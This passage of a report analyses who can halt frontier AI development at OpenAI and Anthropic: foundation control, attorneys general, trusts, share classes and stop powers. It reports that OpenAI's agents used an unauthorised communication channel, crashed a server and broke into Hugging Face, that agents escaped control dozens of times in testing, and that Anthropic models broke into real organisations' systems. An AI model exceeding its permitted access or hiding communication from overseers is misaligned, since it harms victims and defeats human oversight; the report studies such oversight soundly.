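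This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can block a product the company wanted to sell, even on the eve of its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The same objection would apply to a decision to release it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, called the changes of pace a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that "predictable, verifiable pacing" was needed. OpenAI's pauses were neither predictable nor verifiable, since outsiders could not have known beforehand what would trigger them or how long they would last, and they learned of the first one from the company.

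### Why the leaders say they cannot slow down alone

In September 2026 several leaders of these companies said that AI was advancing too fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow the improvement of frontier models, and promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Altman agreed and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

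*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects these statements and explains the constraint behind them. A company can slow its own work but can't make its rivals do the same. If it pauses and they don't, it could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Countries face the same problem. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only so far, because they feel they must stay ahead of China, and that a wider international agreement is unlikely.

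Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them multi-year. A company with such commitments needs continuing revenue, which is hard to earn from a model it withholds.

OpenAI's pauses suggest that companies are less constrained than their leaders imply. OpenAI twice paused some of its work for days or weeks without waiting for Anthropic or Google. A company can evidently manage a short pause, but nobody has shown that it could manage one of six months, and a serious safety problem might take that long to solve. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because labs have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

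A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, at least within one country. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and says it will work on voluntary standards with other labs in the meantime. But Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, have played down fears of runaway AI, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump said on September 29 that he would "never stifle" the technology, and announced a voluntary accord rather than mandatory requirements.

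### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for telling a working stop authority from a description of one. A company that says who can stop a dangerous decision must give four things:

- a person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title;
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
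- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has.

OpenAI's weakest result is on the first test. Its framework gives the decision to "the CEO or a person designated by them". The chief executive is publicly known, but a delegate could approve a release without ever being publicly named. Anthropic's 2025 policy was a little better because it specified two posts and allowed no anonymous delegate, though it still gave job titles rather than names. Google DeepMind fails the test outright because it doesn't name its governance body.

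Dates are easy to provide, and OpenAI gives them for its framework, its pauses and Control Room. Its figures of 15 minutes, two and a half hours and 35 seconds are useful, particularly because the second is embarrassing, but all three come from the company and measure how quickly it reacts. They don't show how often anyone objects to a decision or whether objecting changes the outcome. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops followed false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most revealing figure. For OpenAI, that would include the times when the advisory group opposed a release and the chief executive gave way.

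Anthropic has reported that it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. That count is valuable, but it doesn't show who could have stopped the tests.

OpenAI does best on the fourth part because it has stopped training runs and withheld a product. However, outsiders did not observe those decisions, and during the September run the staff responsible were unsure whether to use their formal option to stop.

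A company could pass all four parts of the test and still answer to nobody, since the test requires only publication. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and present publication as a first step that one company can take alone, to be followed by a contract that lets an outsider stop specified actions, and then by a law. They compare the outsider to a bank supervisor, who does not depend on the bank for pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can freeze a product if necessary. As of October, they had found no lab that described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything.

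The nearest thing so far is a pilot that began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

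The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Even with full access, the assessors would still be what Rosenbacke and colleagues call evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such a team to have the power to block a release or a large training run, and to be paid from a pooled fund so that no company could cut off its money after an unwelcome decision.

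## OpenAI: a foundation in control, under conditions set by two attorneys general

A committee of the charity that controls OpenAI can stop a release, which outside assessors cannot do. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received only about a quarter of the equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares and promises OpenAI made to the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware.

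### From a charity to a capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, incorporated in Delaware. A non-profit has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated purpose, which for OpenAI is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Donations could not pay for the computers that this research needed, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the charity would get anything above that. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

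The charity's board governed the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on its members. In principle, the directors could dismiss a successful chief executive or withdraw a profitable product, however much money investors had at stake. The charity kept this control as the business grew into one of the world's most valuable companies.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, whom the four also removed as board chair.

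Investors pressed the board to reverse the decision, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. By Monday most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it despite having voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, Altman and the board agreed on terms for his return. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

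OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal, and published a summary in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct did not require dismissal.

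The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. But the loss of trust was partly related to safety, because directors who depend on the chief executive for information cannot supervise risks they are not told about. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The board's power failed because the directors controlled little beyond Altman's job. They could not make employees stay, and much of the company's value lay in what those employees knew. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, most of the staff might have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the charity had no authority. Even if the board had fully explained the firing, employees would still have had a financial interest in his return.

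A power to delay one model should be easier to use, since few staff would resign over a two-week delay. But a halt long enough to threaten the company's valuation could bring back the pressures of 2023.

### Why two state officials had a say

If the directors of an ordinary company betray its purpose, shareholders can sue them. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too large and vague a group to sue, so state law has the attorney general act for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere, so both offices had authority over OpenAI.

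Voters in each state elect their attorney general, which gives the public a link to OpenAI's governance that most companies lack. The link is weak because Delaware has only about a million residents, and nobody else can vote its attorney general out. The AI industry can also try to influence who holds the office. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that a new political group linked to the industry had paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary.

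California had used this power on a large scale in the 1990s. When non-profit health-care providers became for-profit companies, its attorneys general kept charitable assets in public use. The California Wellness Foundation began with assets from one such conversion. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, petitioners asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to act similarly and have OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to other non-profits. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and planned changes.

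OpenAI's original plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated, for about a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would still control. Jennings announced on October 28, 2025, that she would not object.

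Both attorneys general had leverage because they could challenge a transaction that OpenAI wanted to complete. Once the transaction closed, they could no longer get concessions by withholding their agreement.

### What OpenAI promised

Bonta's office and OpenAI set out their terms in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings obtained very similar commitments. The Foundation holds Class N shares, which let it remove the company's directors and give it the sole power to appoint them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue new shares with votes on directors.

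The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, whereas the law requires directors of other public benefit corporations to balance competing interests. This rule doesn't guarantee caution, because a director who sincerely believed that humanity would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI first could vote for a risky release to serve the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require additional safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases, but not halting training runs or internal deployment. The approval right might cover those too, but outsiders cannot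 tell because OpenAI has not published the contract.

The main powers under the California agreement work as follows.

| Power | Who acts, and when | What they can do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing directors | The Foundation's board, at any time | Appoint and remove the company's directors | No fixed period |
| Safety oversight | The Safety and Security Committee, if it learns of a problem | Require safeguards or halt a release | No fixed period |
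| Advance notice | California's attorney general, before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | Demand information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense | At least 21 days |
| Enforcement | California's attorney general, after a suspected breach | Ask the San Francisco Superior Court for an order | Depends on the court |

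The 21 days give the attorney general time to prepare a lawsuit, but the agreement provides no veto and lists no penalties for a breach. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it, so a user or a company that one of OpenAI's models has attacked has no evident right to enforce it. But neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and Bonta reserved all the office's other legal powers. He also agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told the office was accurate, so the state might have grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI had left out something important.

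OpenAI's duties to the public are much lighter than its duties to the two offices. The company must publish its charter and, at least once a year, a report on progress toward its mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, and members of one Foundation committee must be available to do so twice a year, but minutes need not be published. The public therefore relies on the attorneys general to notice a breach and decide that it is worth pursuing.

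### Better than the first plan, but how independent?

Even opponents of the restructuring thought the two attorneys general had improved it. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change, calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The original proposal would have ended the charity's oversight of the company. The coalition gives most weight to the rule that puts the mission ahead of shareholders in safety decisions.

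The result is weaker than the 2019 structure. Investors' returns are no longer capped, so the charity has lost its claim to profits above the cap. In exchange it received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, as CalMatters reported. Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation's stake had grown to nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and it funds grants on health, jobs and AI safety. If the committee held back an important model, the stake could lose value and the Foundation would have less to give away. Its directors would face that conflict even if they had no other ties to the company.

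Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's board, most of its directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves. The agreement addresses their divided loyalties mainly by requiring annual training, which the company's compliance chief helps to provide.

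Some directors also have ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies.

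The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and can attend all meetings of the company's board. Christiano joined on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director. While at OpenAI, he helped develop a way to train models on human feedback. He later founded a non-profit for AI safety research and advised the US government. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

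Christiano is clearly willing to criticise the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The public would notice if such a director resigned in protest, so Christiano may have more influence than one vote in eleven suggests. Christiano also wants people to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, but OpenAI has published little about what the committee does.

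Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, calling the charity's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed, which supports Weissman's doubts about its strength. Since then, somewhat better evidence has emerged that the committee can affect a release.

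### How the committee has used its powers

In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models were involved or why. Without those details, the lack of resistance could mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee had asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

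The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May 12. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

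Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation. If the committee did not know about the warnings, it could not have used its authority at the time, and if it did know, it apparently let the tests continue. Either way, the danger arose during testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it.

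The committee also seems short of staff. Its members serve part-time, and as of September Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support their oversight. The Foundation could demand more help, because the agreement obliges the company to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement about what is reasonable. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

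### What the attorneys general did next

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

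California sued the Foundation and the company on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, the promise of regular meetings and timely information did not give the office what it needed to supervise the company.

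The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that the company has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

The laws listed on the front page of the complaint, on unfair competition and public nuisance, apply even to businesses that have never been charities. They may be more useful than the express power to halt a release, because a court order could cover how OpenAI tests its models. But the state sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a lawsuit only starts the process of obtaining such an order.

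### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company had not settled on a date and said it might wait, because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In May, a coalition had asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before any listing. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition called for an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects those assets from conflicts of interest.

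OpenAI would have to give California 21 days' notice of a listing only if the terms involved one of the specified changes, such as weaker Class N rights. Delaware's condition is broader and requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

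If the Foundation keeps its sole power to appoint directors, buyers of the listed shares will have a claim on OpenAI's profits but no say in choosing its board. OpenAI would then probably count as a controlled company, but the agreement with California would still require most of its directors to be independent. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares, and nine of that board's 11 members also help run the company.

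## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and founders who hold most votes

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It has never been a charity, so no attorney general negotiated over its structure as two did over OpenAI's. Anthropic designed the structure itself, and investors who bought the shares accepted it as it was. Control is split between a trust with no financial stake and seven founders who together own about 9% of the company.

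### Five classes of shares

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 because it thought the public benefit corporation form was not enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the form lets directors weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. The trust was meant to fill that gap by electing directors. It chose one of five at first, and its share was to grow to a majority.

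Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and revised it in November. The prospectus describes five classes of stock, which separate voting rights from rights to profits. NDTV Profit explains each class.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
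| A | Public investors and the founders as individuals | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Alphabet | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, although some decisions need a larger majority. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are generally split the same way as the Class A holders' votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore has much less personal control than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta.

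Together, however, the founders can outvote everyone else while owning a small part of the equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Amodei's stake at 1.3%, and the other six founders each hold almost the same number of shares. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of the company and Amazon close to 11%, all in non-voting stock.

### The seventh director

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of directors, which press reports usually give as four of the seven. In the more qualified account in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three directors directly, and the other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's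 nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust can elect most of the board. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and KSL, a Utah news site, reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She also chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister. The trust's power to elect most directors therefore legally allows an executive to sit on the committee that can block the fourth director, whom the trust needs for its majority.

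### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they could not dismiss him themselves. Only the board can do that, and they would need four of its seven votes. They could replace any of the three directors they elect directly who disagreed with them. The fourth vote would have to come from the seventh director or from someone the founders had elected. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trust would need the consent of his sister's committee to remove that director. The timing would depend mostly on how quickly the trustees could find replacements and win over one more director.

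After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen there. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening.

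The terms in the prospectus favor Israel's side of the argument about a sudden dismissal. At OpenAI, four directors who agreed were enough to dismiss the chief executive, but at Anthropic at least one of the four would have to be someone elected by the founders or accepted by a committee they probably control. That should reassure investors who fear another boardroom crisis, but it also makes the trust a weaker check on the chief executive. If the board did dismiss Amodei, employees could still threaten to leave, as most of OpenAI's did.

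### Stopping a release

The trust has no vote on whether Anthropic releases a model. Its trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, and under the original design they also get advance notice of some board decisions that could significantly change the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A release that executives approve themselves may not count as a board decision, so this design might not give the trustees notice of it. Anthropic's 2025 safety framework partly closed that gap by requiring notice.

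Trustees who objected to a release could ask the directors to delay it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace three of them, but by then the model would probably be in use. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors". The power to replace directors is better suited to a long disagreement, such as one over repeated neglect of safety, than to a release decision that the company makes in days.

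The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Anthropic says the trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. The prospectus does not clearly give this committee the power to halt a release, as OpenAI's committee can, so nobody outside can count on it to stop a dangerous model. The trustees would find it even harder to stop training runs and internal deployment, because they might not hear about them in time.

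### Changing the structure

Before the listing, investors could override the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected the public evidence and found that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Lawyers who had described the arrangement called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders. Fortune (2026) still reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

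Anthropic's charter gave the trust some protection, because changing the trust's powers there also required the agreement of at least 75% of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later analysis on the forum LessWrong. On a board of seven, that would mean six votes, so the three directors whom the trust elects directly could block a change together. But the trust also has a separate agreement, and changing that agreement might not require the board's approval.

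The listing seems to have given the power to overrule the trust to different people. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule it together. Class E shares give employees votes on certain special matters, probably including overruling the trust, and employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is thezvi's interpretation, not Anthropic's wording. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

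If thezvi is right, the people the trust exists to check can now overrule it. Investors might have used their override when the trust cost them money, but they were at least independent of management. Employees may be more careful than investors, since some joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and those with the most Class E votes have promised the most stock to charity. But employees work for the founders, so they lack the investors' independence.

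The founders' power will eventually end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The handover would take about a year and a half in total. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the Class E shares would expire. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all of their directors at once.

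The trust would keep its seats, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on. But thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trust would be strongest only after the founders had made the decisions it was created to check.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, but only four were filled after the latest appointment, which Kahn (2026) reported on October 21 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs.

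None of the four made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have. Paul Christiano, an earlier trustee, had that background and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. thezvi sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's experience of making decisions in a crisis may be very valuable. But the four would need help from outside experts, or from the staff whose work they were judging, to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

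Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so a release that raised the share price would not make them richer. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that they choose new trustees themselves, in consultation with the company. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

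Cuéllar's career at Anthropic shows a gap in these protections. A former justice of California's Supreme Court, he became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be the company's first chief global affairs officer. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. There is no evidence that he was lenient as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to avoid quarrels with its leaders, even if the trustee owns no shares. A rule that made trustees wait a few years before joining Anthropic would weaken that incentive.

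### Guardians who do too little or too much

Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect are one version of an older idea of giving part of a company's governance to people who protect its purpose rather than its profits. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper that Fortune covered in June, argues that such people may do too little or too much. Its evidence comes from OpenAI and from Unilever, the consumer-goods company that bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000.

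As part of that purchase, Unilever agreed that an independent board would look after Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by pulling pension money out of Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories. The board sued, a judge declined to intervene, and the two sides settled.

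Unilever's shareholders could reasonably complain that the guardians had done too much, since a small subsidiary had drawn the whole group into a political dispute, while supporters of the boycott could complain that they had achieved too little, because the ice cream stayed on sale. Both complaints fit OpenAI's old board, which dismissed a chief executive without persuading others that it had to and then lost the fight within days. In both cases the guardians had a legal power but did not control what the business depended on, because Unilever could sell the Israeli operation and OpenAI's employees could leave.

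Fortune reports that the paper rates Anthropic's model above OpenAI's but does not treat Anthropic's tension between mission and profit as resolved. It identifies the investors' power to end the trust as the main difference between the two models. That power is a remedy for trustees who do too much, but it makes them more likely to do too little, because trustees who know that others can abolish the trust will hesitate to test its limits. Doing too little is the bigger danger at Anthropic. Even reckless trustees could do only limited damage, since the trust cannot run the company, dismiss its chief executive or withdraw a product, but timid trustees would leave the founders almost unchecked.

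### Drift towards profit

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on "amoral drift" also treats weakness as the main problem. It warns that an AI company with a stated moral purpose will slide towards whatever makes money, and that unusual governance may not prevent this. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had earlier described one way this can happen. A bidder offers more than the shares are worth for a company that gives up profit for ethical reasons, planning to drop the ethics. Each small shareholder accepts because one holding will not decide the outcome. The company is then taken over even if most of its shareholders would have preferred to keep it as it was.

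Gadinis makes a similar point about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, he was offering so much that their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. Anthropic has more protection against such a purchase than its legal form alone provides, because someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes and none of the trust's board seats.

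The best argument for insulating a company from its investors is that directors would find it hard to hold back a profitable model if shareholders could replace them after a bad quarter. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a cost to the share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the warning also covers decisions that conflict with investors' long-term interests, not only their short-term ones.

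Besides takeovers and shareholder votes, Anthropic faces commercial pressure from its computing contracts and its rivals. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, found about $450 billion of cloud computing agreements in the draft prospectus, most of which can't be cancelled, to be paid over seven to ten years. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion of this and Amazon $110 billion, however much computing it uses. Neither company can vote its Anthropic shares, but Anthropic must keep earning enough to pay both. According to thezvi, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up AI development.

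Anthropic's conduct gives both sides something to point to. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi follows an exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money or goodwill:

- It delayed its Mythos model and filtered requests about biology aggressively.
- It refused the Pentagon's terms and would not sell to companies based in China.
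- It supported California's SB 53 and export controls.

Calvin gave examples to the contrary: Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, adopted a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on internal deployment, and circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei disputed some of these points. In thezvi's judgement, Amodei's own examples were real sacrifices, though in several cases other considerations had forced the company to make them.

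The sacrifices Amodei cites are decent evidence that insulation from investors can work, but weak evidence for the trust, because the trustees forced none of them on unwilling founders. They support confidence in the founders, who controlled the company when they made those choices and still do. That confidence may be justified, but outsiders would have to trust any four of seven people for as long as the Class F share lasts.

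### To whom the trustees answer

The trust makes some of Anthropic's directors accountable to people other than investors, which the law does not require of a public benefit corporation. The trustees can question those directors, judge their answers and remove them, so they are a working accountability forum in Mark Bovens's terms. Whether that forum is democratic depends on who can question, judge and remove the trustees.

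Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal and has no particular beneficiaries. In most trusts, beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The trust's goal, like the company's, is the long-term benefit of humanity, but that gives members of the public no right to enforce it. According to the legal account quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough can enforce the trust agreement. The trustees may need to oppose the interests of these same parties.

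Unlike most directors of OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board. But no public official has a role at the trust like the one the California attorney general has at OpenAI. A trustee who ignored a serious danger would risk embarrassment, and might lose the seat if the other trustees cared enough to act.

Anthropic could reduce this problem without giving up its independence from investors. The trustees could publish what notice they received before each major release, what advice they gave and whether the executives followed it. They could also let a public body nominate one or two of their successors. Gadinis expects the listing to make Anthropic more open anyway, because securities law requires it and investors will ask questions. In the prospectus, however, Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result of a director election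 "regardless of how they vote".

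## What shareholders can and cannot change

Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), so people who buy shares in these companies have little more say than those who buy Anthropic's Class A shares. Under the usual US rules, shareholders can put pressure on a company in five ways.

| Tool | Who can use it | Time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
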